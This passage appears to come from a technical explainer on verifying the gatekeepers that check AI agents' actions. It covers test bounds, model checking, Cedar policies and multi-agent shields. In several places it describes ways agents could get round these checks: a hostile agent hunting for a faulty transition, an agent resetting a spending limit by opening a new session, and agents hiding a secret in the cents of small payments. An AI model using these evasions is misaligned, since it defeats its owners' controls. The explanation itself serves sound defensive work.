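| 3,522 | 5% |

After 1,176 random tests, the tester has done as much work as trying every transition once, but has tried some transitions several times and others never. Reducing the chance of missing a particular transition to 5% takes about three times as many tests as checking them all.

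Normally the tester doesn't know how many faults there are, and wants to know how high the failure rate could be after n passes and no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

3/n.

For 1,176 passes, the bound is about 0.26%. (The Wilson interval, which Zhang and colleagues used for agents that read screens, gives a slightly more cautious 0.33%.) That rate would mean three faulty transitions out of 1,176, which the random tests can't rule out. Trying each transition once would rule them all out. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million passes.

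The main advantage of sampling is that the bound depends only on the number of tests. Three million passes give the same bound for a tiny warehouse as for a system with too many states to list.

However, the bound holds only for transitions drawn the way the tester drew them, and agents don't choose their moves at random. If the one faulty transition saves time, an agent trained to deliver quickly may use it on every trip. A hostile agent will search for it. A fault that causes 0.085% of random tests to fail could then cause a failure every time the system is used. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a gatekeeper can withstand any proposer.

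### How quickly the cases multiply

Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have about 10^20 possible placements. If each robot can stay where it is or move in one of four directions, each placement allows 5^10 joint moves, or about 9.8 million. At 0.36 microseconds per check, checking every move from every placement would take roughly 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. This calculation doesn't include differences in battery charge.

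The gatekeeper itself still runs almost instantly. When the proposer requests a joint move, the gatekeeper calculates ten new positions and compares 45 pairs of robots to see whether any two are in the same cell. So engineers can still run this kind of gatekeeper in a much larger warehouse, but they can't test it by trying every case.

### Covering cases without listing them

In *model checking*, a program examines all the possible behaviour of a model. The simplest method is to list every state. *Symbolic* model checking instead uses formulas to describe whole sets of states. For example, the short formula "Robots 1 and 2 are in different cells" covers 99% of the ways to put ten robots on 100 cells if robots may share a cell. The model checker starts with a formula for the possible starting states and adds the states that are one step away. It repeats this until nothing new appears, then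 checks whether the result includes an unsafe state. This method can handle enormous numbers of states, but it is less predictable than listing them, because the formulas for some systems become too big for the computer and it is hard to tell in advance which systems those are.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a related method for Cedar, its language for access rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a program that translates two sets of rules into formulas. A solver then looks for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. In one example, a photo-sharing service lets people see their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, the last of which blocks access to private files. The new rules look equivalent but are stricter, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. The solver finds this difference, which a handful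 of test cases could easily have missed.

AWS has a proof in Lean that the translation into formulas is correct. The analysis requires a restricted language. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes how to reduce this kind of analysis to a logic in which a solver can decide every question.

*Bounded* model checking limits the length of the runs it examines. A solver looks for a sequence of at most k steps that ends in an unsafe state, and if it finds one, it shows the engineers the steps. This is a good way to find bugs, but it ignores everything after step k. Suppose the robots start with 50 units of charge, each joint move uses one unit, and the gatekeeper wrongly allows moves when the battery is empty. The charge can't become negative before step 51, so a search limited to 20 steps finds nothing wrong.

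An inductive proof, like the one behind the travel contract, has no such limit. Ciliberto and colleagues couldn't list the contract's states, because the messages that might arrive are unlimited. The proof is easy for the warehouse gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper admits a move only after testing the next state, and the same proof works for two robots or ten thousand. But somebody has to find an invariant strong enough for the induction to work, as with the etcd Raft protocol, and if the attempt fails, the system may still be safe.

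*Abstraction* replaces the system with a smaller one that still includes all the relevant behaviour. A collision involves only two robots, so engineers could check a single pair on the full grid. The pair has 9,900 placements in different cells and 25 joint moves from each, for a total of 247,500 transitions. Checking them all would take less than a tenth of a second. If the gatekeeper uses the same code for every pair, the result applies to all 45 pairs.

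Checking a smaller model can miss errors in whatever the model omits. A gatekeeper that accidentally skipped the 45th pair would pass, because the mistake is in the loop over the pairs, which the two-robot model leaves out. That model also omits the battery that all ten robots share. An abstraction that is too rough can also cause false alarms. If it leaves out the walls between cells, it may report collisions that could never happen.

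Another way to keep a model small is to build it from the robot's immediate surroundings while the robot is running. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) does this with sensor readings to plan a sequence of simple controllers. The guarantee then depends on what the sensors have detected and has to be renewed as the robot moves.

### Faults around verified code

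A proof about a program can be correct while the code around the program still fails, as happened with the verified compression program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. In systems of this kind, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent. After more than eight months of reading code and running tests, they had found 16 bugs:

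| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disks | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 |
| The protocols themselves | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in practical use. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But they searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs prevented the kind of mistake they were meant to rule out.

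Several of the 16 bugs would be dangerous in a gatekeeper. In one system, a client could put a line break in the middle of a request, and the server would treat what followed as a second command. A gatekeeper with this fault might check one payment and then make a second one it hadn't checked. Another bug made the server erase its old snapshot on disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. If a gatekeeper lost its ledger of payments this way, the agent could spend the same money again.

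One of the tool bugs caused a build program to report that any program was verified, even one that asserted something false. The build program stopped reading after the verifier's message that there were no errors, so it missed the next message, which showed that the prover had crashed. A gatekeeper should treat a crash, a timeout or an unrecognized answer as a refusal.

Specifications are harder to test because there is usually nothing to compare them with. Fonseca and colleagues tried *negative testing*, in which testers break a program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. One specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once, although the server did so. They changed seven lines to disable duplicate detection, and the program still passed. The developers replied that they already knew about this and did not consider it a bug, so the two groups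 of experts had understood the same specification differently.

Negative testing would be easy to add to the warehouse study. If someone deleted the hazard rule from the gatekeeper, a good test should show that the gatekeeper now admits unsafe moves. But if the test takes its definition of safety from the same code, the gatekeeper will get another perfect score.

Fonseca and colleagues then built PK, a set of testing tools for the code around the verified part. PK duplicates network messages, interrupts disk operations and submits programs that the verifier should reject. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The tools don't test the verified code, which saves a great deal of work.

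More recent experience supports the same conclusion. Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, has found bugs in implementations of Raft, even though the protocol has a formal specification. Antithesis has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also says there would have been far more bugs without the specification.

### Proof and random testing in Cedar

Cedar's developers planned for both kinds of fault from the start. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they wrote the main parts of the system twice. One version is a simple model in Lean, with 1,673 lines of code and 5,714 lines of proofs. The other, which customers use, has 15,693 lines of Rust. It is longer partly because it also has to produce helpful error messages.

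The proofs are about the model. They show, for example, that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it or if no rule permits it. The largest proof concerns the validator, which checks rules for certain errors before anyone uses them. That proof took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

The developers use *differential random testing* to check that the Rust code matches the model. A program generates millions of rules and requests, gives each one to both versions, and reports any difference in the results. For parts that have no model, such as the parser that reads the text of the rules, they test properties of the Rust code directly. For instance, printing a rule as text and reading it back in should produce the same rule. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day, and AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and differential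 tests are up to date.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 | The Rust code accepted a number format in internet addresses that the model rejected |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The program that tidies up the layout of rules deleted some comments |

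The methods found different faults. Random testing missed the bug that kept the validator from finishing, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, so the developers found the bug when they couldn't prove that the validator does. The proofs couldn't reveal faults in the parser because it has no model.

Comparing two versions can also show that the model is wrong. In one case, the Lean model rejected a valid internet address that the Rust code accepted. In another, the two versions measured the length of text differently, and the developers removed the feature because they thought it would confuse users. The warehouse test could not find such mistakes if it shared a transition function with the gatekeeper. If the same person misunderstands a rule and writes it into both versions, the test will still pass.

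Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce or failed to produce. Another three needed badly formed rules or other files, but the generator made only well-formed ones. The last three were in functions that no test called. Running the same tests for longer would probably have helped only with the first three.

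How a generator chooses its inputs therefore matters, because even millions of tests provide much less assurance if a third of them are trivial. One of Cedar's generators could reach every line of the relevant code, yet more than a third of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false". The developers added another generator that reduced this share to about a tenth.

### Cedar as a gatekeeper for agents

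Since March 2026, AWS customers have been able to use Cedar to control AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service in which a gateway intercepts each tool call an agent makes and checks it against the customer's rules. The agent doesn't attach a certificate to the call. The gateway blocks any call that the rules don't permit.

Before the rules take effect, the solver analyses the whole set. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits refunds for customers whose status is both gold and platinum. Nobody has both, so the rule never permits anything, and its author probably meant "or". Another rule permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order. The analysis covers all possible requests, so it finds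 such mistakes even if nobody thought to test for them. It can't find a mistake in a rule that is logically consistent, such as a refund limit of 5,000 dollars that should have been 500.

The code around Cedar can still go wrong, as it did in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. NIST's *CVE-2026-55772 Detail* describes a flaw in the library that lets Java programs use Cedar. Under some circumstances, the Rust evaluator could treat data from the library as the wrong type. The developers have fixed the flaw, which was at the boundary between two programs and outside the model that the proofs cover.

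Cedar's biggest limitation for agents is that it evaluates each request separately, so it can't enforce a spending limit over several payments. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how easy it is to get such a rule wrong. If the limit is 5,000 dollars and an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once, a rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because none has finished yet. Adding up requested transfers instead blocks the third. For the same reason, the travel contract's ledger records payments before they go out.

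Cedar's solver can't analyse rules about history, so a customer who wants to limit total spending has to test the rules that enforce the limit on examples, instead of checking them for every possible request. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each session has its own history, and whoever calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. If an agent can choose the identifier, it can get around the limit by starting a new session with a new count. Tests that use only one session would miss this.

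## Several agents under one gatekeeper

Suppose two agents share an unspent budget of 100 EUR. Each agent asks to pay 60 EUR and attaches a valid proof that the payment fits the budget. If the gatekeeper checks both proofs against the same balance and then runs both payments, the agents spend 120 EUR.

Both proofs are correct, but each shows only that its payment is safe if it is made next, and only one of them can be. This can happen even when the agents are honest and don't know about each other, and it becomes more likely as more agents share an account, a folder or a warehouse floor.

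### Four ways to share a budget

The gatekeeper can treat the two payments as one *joint action* and require a proof about the pair, as Tesseract Academy's warehouse gatekeeper does when it checks both robots' moves together. The agents can still make any two payments that total at most 100 EUR, but they have to wait for each other, and the number of possible joint actions multiplies with every extra agent. If A and B have different owners, neither may know what the other will request, so somebody else would have to write the proof.

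A simpler remedy is to run one request at a time, as the loop designed by Ciliberto and colleagues does. Once A's payment has run, B's proof is no longer valid because it cites a view from before the payment. B has to look again, sees 40 EUR and can't prove that 60 EUR fits. This is slow when proofs are hard to find. Suppose ten agents each need 10 seconds to prove an action, and every action that runs forces the others to start again. They need 100 seconds instead of 10 and have to find 55 proofs instead of ten. For one-line proofs about a budget, the delay would hardly matter.

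Ciliberto and colleagues designed the loop for a single agent. They leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper, which they don't seem to have published yet. Their safety theorem covers a team that works inside the sandbox and sends all its requests through one loop, because the team counts as one agent. But the theorem doesn't ensure that every member gets a turn. In the published loop, a new request replaces the previous one and clears its result. This is harmless with one agent, but in a team, one member could keep cancelling another's requests.

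With *reservations*, the agents still take turns, but only briefly. A asks the gatekeeper to set 60 EUR aside, after which B can reserve at most 40 EUR. A then only has to prove that its payment stays within its own 60 EUR, and nothing B spends can make that proof out of date. However, no other agent can use the reserved money. If A reserves 60 EUR and spends only 20 EUR, B had to do without 40 EUR that nobody used. A reservation should therefore expire unless the agent renews it.

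The designers can also give each agent a fixed allowance of 50 EUR. The agents then never have to wait for each other, but neither can pay 60 EUR, even if the other spends nothing.

| Remedy | What happens to the two requests for 60 EUR | Cost in speed | Cost in freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | The pair fails, but either payment could run alone | Agents wait for each other, and joint proofs can be hard to arrange | None |
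| One request at a time | A's payment runs and B's fails | Each action makes the other agents' proofs out of date | None, but the order decides who gets the money |
| Reservations | A reserves 60 EUR and B can reserve at most 40 EUR | Agents take turns only to reserve | Nobody else can use money that an agent has reserved |
| Fixed allowances | Both fail | None | An agent can't use what the other leaves |

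*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of the loss of freedom. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The team earns most if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, and the team loses its best option.

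If agent 2 makes a binding commitment to choose 0, that option is restored, because agent 1 is then free to choose either number. In the budget example, this is like replacing two allowances of 50 EUR with one of 60 EUR and one of 40 EUR. Three of the four combinations are safe, but agents that choose independently can still have access to at most two of them. To keep all three available, the agents have to communicate, or something has to check their choices together.

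### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Taking turns doesn't prevent harm that builds up over several steps, each of which the rules permit. Suppose a company has three agents. The research agent reads a confidential price list and saves a summary in a shared folder. The office agent compresses the folder into an archive and creates a link that anyone can open. The sales agent emails the link to a customer. Each action is routine, but together they give the company's prices to an outsider.

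A gatekeeper that only checks whether each agent may use each tool will admit every step. It can block the unsafe step by enforcing a constraint on the state, such as "Nobody outside the company can open a file that contains confidential information." The earlier steps still go through, but the office agent can't prove that creating the link is safe, because the link would let anyone open the archive.

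This works only if the state contains enough history. For a group of agents, it has to record at least

- which files contain or derive from confidential ones,
- who can open each file, including through links,
- how much all the agents together have used of anything with a limit,
- which requests the gatekeeper has admitted but not finished, and
- which data came from an untrusted source, since one agent may save a web page that another reads days later as an ordinary file.

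One missing fact can defeat the constraint. If the model of the compression tool doesn't pass the "confidential" label from the summary to the archive, the office agent can find a valid proof that publishing the archive is safe.

The gatekeeper also has to track history by shared resource rather than by agent or session. With separate histories, as in AWS's Dogwood, two agents in different sessions could each spend up to the full limit. Labels spread faster among agents that share files, so a busy folder may soon contain nothing an agent can send outside the company. Somebody then needs the authority to remove labels, and those decisions become part of the trusted computing base.

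### Relying on what other agents do

Checking the whole group at once soon takes too much computation, so engineers try to verify each agent separately. But an agent's safety may depend on what the others do. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each agent's guarantee is stated along with what it assumes about the others. An engineer proves separately that each guarantee holds under its assumptions, then shows that the agents' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions.

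*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses a line of cars as an example. Every second, each car except the leader chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay above zero and below 200 metres. After a collision, both cars stand still and cannot be controlled.

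A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Only the last car, which has no car behind it, can guarantee without any assumptions that it won't hit the car in front. The car in front can then assume that it won't be hit from behind and give the same guarantee to the car ahead of it, and so on up the line.

Computing separate shields can take far less time than computing one shield for all the agents. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for a line of three cars and stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. However, they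 had to choose the guarantees by hand, which they call an art.

The cars work because each one relies only on cars behind it. Circular assumptions are more dangerous. Suppose A keeps its promise if B does, and B keeps its promise if A does. Both statements are true even if both agents break their promises, so they don't prove that the agents are safe.

Adalat and colleagues found a sound way to use circular promises, by checking all of them together over time. Their program looks for a set of states in which every agent has a list of permitted actions. Every combination of permitted actions must keep all the promises and lead to another state in the set. If the system starts in this set, there can be no first moment when a promise breaks, so no promise ever breaks. The agents don't have to be trustworthy, because each agent's shield blocks actions that aren't on that agent's list.

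In one test environment, a runner has to pass through two doors, each of which stays open only while a helper stands on a plate. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A cautious shield has to keep the runner away from both doors if the helpers might leave their plates at any time, but the runner can go through if the helpers' own shields stop them from leaving.

Adalat and colleagues tried this in six simulated environments, including trains, a warehouse and a line of cars. In three of them, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. Where ordinary independent shields did work, the new shields gave higher rewards, approaching those of a centrally controlled team. In the largest cases, the program tried up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified at most 390. The program considers only short promises, so the agents can't follow the best safe plan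 if none of the certified sets allows it.

Dewes and Dimitrova's *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses contracts for agents that have their own tasks and share a safety constraint. Agents can meet the requirements to varying degrees. Henriksen and Filinski's *Towards PCC for Concurrent and Distributed Systems*, an early attempt to extend proof-carrying code to concurrent programs, models the agreements between the programs as economic games.

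### Combining tools that engineers verified separately

Tools can also interfere with each other when only one agent uses them. Ciliberto and colleagues package each service's tools into a *capability module*, together with their models and the proofs about them. Each module also has an *idle model*, which describes what may change while none of the module's tools is running. For example, a merchant may collect a payment that the agent authorised an hour ago, or a hotel may cancel a room.

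To combine a payment module with a booking module, engineers put their states side by side. Write s₁ for the state of the payments and s₂ for the state of the bookings. Leaving out the inputs, the model of a payment in the combined system is

D((s₁, s₂), (s₁′, s₂′)) holds exactly when D_pay(s₁, s₁′) and D_idle(s₂, s₂′) both hold.

The payment has its usual effects on the payment records, while the bookings may change only in ways that their idle model allows. Ciliberto and colleagues call this combination a *product*.

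The product is valid only if running the modules together has no effects beyond those engineers allowed for when they verified each module. Suppose the booking site has stored the family's card and charges it directly. A booking then changes the account balance, but the payment module's idle model allows only for charges that its own tool has authorised. Both sets of proofs were correct when the modules ran separately, but the combined model leaves out a payment. The engineers have to either add such charges to the idle model and verify it again, or make the booking site use the payment tool.

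The condition also applies when two tools run at the same time and one finishes early. The module for the tool that finished then has to allow for everything that may happen while the other keeps running.

If the condition holds, and each module's models cover what its tools do, then the combined models cover what the combined system does. This theorem means nobody has to verify every pair of payment and booking services from scratch. A company that changes its booking provider can keep its proofs about payments, as long as it checks that the new provider doesn't interfere with them.

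The theorem doesn't show that the combined system obeys the contract. Suppose the family uses two payment providers under one budget of 2,000 EUR. One module can prove that its provider never charges more than a recorded amount b₁, and the other can prove the same for b₂. Neither module contains the other's total, so the contract itself must require

b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2,000,

and its authors must prove that the control steps preserve this.

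The design runs one call at a time, but engineers can also allow joint actions by adding a tool that runs two existing tools at once, as a single call. An agent that wants to pay through both providers at the same moment then has to prove one statement about both payments.

When engineers add a new record, they have to check the old tools and the idle models against every claim in it, because a claim can become false without any tool changing the record. Suppose the travel agency adds a list of completed purchases. If an entry means that the hotel confirmed the booking, it stays true after a cancellation, but if it means that the room is still available to the family, a cancellation makes it false.

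### Shields for agents that learn together

Most experiments with several agents use shields rather than proofs. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares two designs. In one, a *central* shield checks the joint action of all the agents and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. The shield also penalizes the agents whose choices it changes, so that they learn to avoid such actions.

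*Factored* shields divide the space instead. In a corridor of six cells, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, an agent asks to leave one shield and join the other, and it stays in cell 4 unless both shields allow the move. The shield for cells 4 to 6 must therefore keep cell 4 free for the agent until the move succeeds.

On four small maps with two agents each, a learning method without a shield averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in tests after training, while the same method with either kind of shield had none. Agents with the central shield also earned higher rewards on three of the four maps. Larger penalties for collisions worked less well than a shield. With a simpler learning method, they led agents on two of the maps to give up on reaching their targets.

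ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. Factored shields worked for four agents in another environment, where they prevented every collision during 20,000 rounds of training. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another. But Brorholt and colleagues point out that factored shields save much work only if few agents ever meet. Agents also need a way to request to join or leave a shield while moving.

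*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies agents that can't communicate and can see only their surroundings. Each agent has its own shield, which tracks the situations that fit what the agent has seen. The shields can keep even blind agents apart by making them follow an agreed sequence of moves.

The table compares a cautious shield with a more permissive one. The agents chose at random among their permitted moves on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells.

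| Agents | How far each agent sees | All reached their targets, cautious shield | All reached their targets, permissive shield | Permissive shield found no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Nothing | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed a collision, whereas unshielded agents collided in 73% of runs with two agents and 97% with three. But the cautious shield prevented collisions largely by making the agents stand still. With two agents, they reached their targets much less often than without a shield (27%).

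The last column is more worrying because it counts the runs in which the permissive shield reached a point where it couldn't offer any action that was sure to be safe. A real robot would still have to do something then, and even stopping might not be safe. A design that can reach such a point needs a fallback control that works without knowing what the other agents will do. Letting the agents see further helped a great deal, as it does for a single agent with hidden state.

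### Commons Harvest

In the game Commons Harvest, several agents pick apples from patches in a shared orchard. Apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so once an agent takes the last apple in a patch, no more will grow there. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the apples soon run out.

Tesseract Academy wrote its own version of the game and put the agents behind a gatekeeper with one rule: no harvest may empty a patch. In a small version, it checked every case. The gatekeeper blocked all 447 harvests that would have killed a patch and admitted the other 1,857. The consultancy then let four greedy agents play a larger game for 200 steps and averaged the results of 20 runs:

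| | Without the gatekeeper | With the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Dead cells, out of 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Apples left | 0 | About 10 |

The agents were equally greedy in both cases, so a rule about the shared resource can prevent a collapse without making the agents less greedy. This is to be expected, though, because the rule forbids the only action that kills a patch. Managers of a real fishery or forest usually don't know exactly how much people can harvest before it stops recovering.

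The orchard can have the same problem as the shared budget. If two agents each pick one of the last two apples in a patch at the same moment, either harvest would be safe alone, but together they empty the patch. The gatekeeper therefore has to check the two harvests together or one after the other.

### Agents that stay within the rules

If the model of a bounded system is accurate and its gatekeeper is sound, the listed invariants hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the gated agents do, even if they conspire against their owners. This guarantee covers only the listed invariants and the modelled actions.

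The gatekeeper doesn't cover agents outside the gate. If a family member also pays from the shared account, the gatekeeper can't refuse the payment, so the budget is safe only if the contract keeps enough in reserve for such payments. Assume-guarantee reasoning has the same weakness. The driver of an ordinary car behind the line has promised nothing, so we can no longer rule out a crash into the last car from behind, and the chain of guarantees loses its starting point.

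Agents can also communicate through channels that the model leaves out. Suppose one agent can read a secret but can't send email, while another can send email but can't read the secret. If both can see the payment records, the first could encode the secret in the cents of a series of small payments, each within the budget. To prevent this, the designers would have to hide the amounts from the second agent or include this flow in the model.

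Adding agents can also invalidate a result. A check of every state of a warehouse with two robots doesn't cover a warehouse with three, and the larger model may have too many states to check. The line of cars is easier to extend than most teams because each new car has the same relationship with its neighbours, so the same shield works for it too.

Even when every invariant holds, the agents may get stuck. Suppose A and B have each reserved 50 EUR of their shared 100 EUR budget, and each needs another 10 EUR before it can buy anything. If both keep what they have and wait for more, neither will ever finish. This is called a *deadlock*. Unlike the dead ends of the robot near the wall, it never endangers safety. Designers can prevent it by making each agent reserve everything it needs in a single request. Letting reservations expire also ends the wait, but the agents may then deadlock again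 in the same way.

One agent may also keep another from finishing its work. If A finds a proof in one second and B needs twenty, A can keep acting, so that B's view of the state is always out of date by the time its proof is ready. The gatekeeper could reserve a period for B, but the other agents would then have to wait. Even if every agent gets to act, the results may be unfair. The orchard rule keeps every patch alive, but it would allow one agent to pick nearly all the apples. If the owners care about shares, they have to include them in the constraint.

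Finally, agents can cooperate in ways that harm other people without breaking their contract. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more convincing. For example, the agents of two hotels could sign a contract under which neither offers a room for less than 200 EUR. A cartel like this often collapses because each member is tempted to undercut the other, but the gatekeeper would block any offer below the agreed price. Gatekeeper operators could require approval or disclosure for certain contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that institutions, not proof checkers, have to decide which agreements to permit.

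## From a checked proof to a safe world

The compliance theorem guarantees that the contract's state always satisfies the constraint, but the family cares about how much money leaves its account and who has its passport. The state only describes these things, and a proof can't show that the description is right. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out in 1985 that a proof relates a system to a model, but never the model to the world. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore state two further conditions, *fidelity* and *adequacy*, under which keeping to the contract also protects the family.

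### Fidelity and adequacy

Let w be the real situation, including every charge to the account and every copy of the passport, and let s be the contract's state. The relation ρ(w, s) holds if s is a true description of w. A true description can be vague. If a ledger entry of 1,000 EUR means "at most 1,000 EUR", it is true whether the hotel has charged 940 EUR or nothing yet.

Fidelity means that a true description stays true:

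If ρ(w, s) holds, and an operation that starts from w and s can lead to w′ and s′, then ρ(w′, s′) holds.

The operation can be a control step or any tool call that the models cover, and w′ and s′ can come from the middle of it. Outside changes also count. The first control step must ensure that the description is also true when the contract starts.

Adequacy means that a compliant state, if it is a true description, guarantees safety:

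If ρ(w, s) and C(s) hold, then Safe(w) holds.

Safe(w) is a formal statement of the protection the parties want, such as "Merchants have charged the account no more than 2,000 EUR." For a contract with a goal, a matching condition requires that whenever the goal holds in the state, the intended outcome has happened in the world.

If these conditions and the assumptions of the compliance theorem hold, then Safe(w) holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. This is the *world-safety theorem*, and its proof is short. The description is true at the start, and fidelity keeps it true through every operation. The compliance theorem shows that the state satisfies C throughout, so adequacy gives Safe(w).

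For the travel budget, the conditions come down to arithmetic. For each payment, let *charged* be the amount merchants have taken, *limit* the most they are allowed to take, and *reserved* the amount in the ledger. The ledger is a true description if

charged ≤ limit ≤ reserved

for every payment. Adding up the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the constraint keeps at or below 2,000 EUR. This proves adequacy.

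Fidelity is harder to establish because it depends on two organisations. The first inequality holds only if the payment provider refuses charges above the limit. The family and the agency didn't build the provider's system, so they have to rely on the provider to enforce the limit. The second inequality holds if the payment tool always writes the ledger entry before it sends the instruction. Engineers can prove that the tool does this.

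### A fee that nobody recorded

Suppose the ledger shows 1,960 EUR, and the hotel adds an unannounced cleaning fee of 60 EUR to a booking that was already at its limit. If the provider pays the fee, the family has spent 2,020 EUR, but the ledger still shows 1,960 EUR and satisfies the constraint. The agent's proofs were all valid and the checker made no mistake, but fidelity has failed because the ledger no longer matches what the family has spent.

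A single-use virtual card that declines any charge above its limit would have stopped the fee, which a better prover could not have done. If the provider allows overruns of up to 5%, the tool can instead reserve 1,050 EUR for a booking of 1,000 EUR.

Designers can also make fidelity easier to achieve by recording weaker claims. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that trades shares. The record "The service quoted 40 EUR at 10:00" stays true even if the price changes, while "The share costs 40 EUR" may be false a second later. But a weaker claim may not be enough for adequacy. If the agent must not pay more than 41 EUR for a share, the old quote doesn't show that an order will stay within the limit.

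The record for a hotel booking might include a claim that the hotel is holding the room until Friday at 18:00. A digital signature can prove that the hotel sent this promise, but whether the room is actually held still depends on the hotel.

### A trip that nobody can take

Suppose a contract requires a return flight to Rome and three nights in a hotel there. The agent books a flight in May and a hotel in June. Both bookings are real and correctly recorded. The agent can prove that it has met the recorded goal, so the agency gets its fee, but the family can't use the trip. Ciliberto and colleagues use a mismatch like this to show that an enforceable agreement may not be the one its parties intended.

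The parties may catch the mistake before signing if their formal description of the intended outcome says that the dates must match. The adequacy condition is then false, so any attempted proof will fail and may reveal the missing clause. If the description also omits this requirement, the proof will succeed, and only somebody who thinks about the actual trip will notice the mistake.

Such gaps are more dangerous when the agent optimises. The cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel will rarely fall on the same dates, so an agent that minimises price is likely to book a useless trip even if it isn't trying to cheat.

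Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI *formalizers* could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but might surprise the parties. In this example, a formalizer could show the family the May flight and the June hotel and ask whether that would be acceptable. This seems useful because people often recognise a bad outcome more easily than they spot a missing clause, but nobody has yet measured how many errors a formalizer would find.

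### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The dispute over formal guarantees for AI is mostly about how far these two conditions can extend beyond bookings and payments. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro took an especially ambitious position in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task). In one of their scenarios, terrorists try to use such an AI to create and spread a virus. DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and an AI that designs molecules would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

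Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticises this proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". More generally, he thinks a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

Current biology supports him on DNA. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting condition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without such data.

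Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied to Hatfield-Dodds and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*. The tool models in the travel contract are of this kind.

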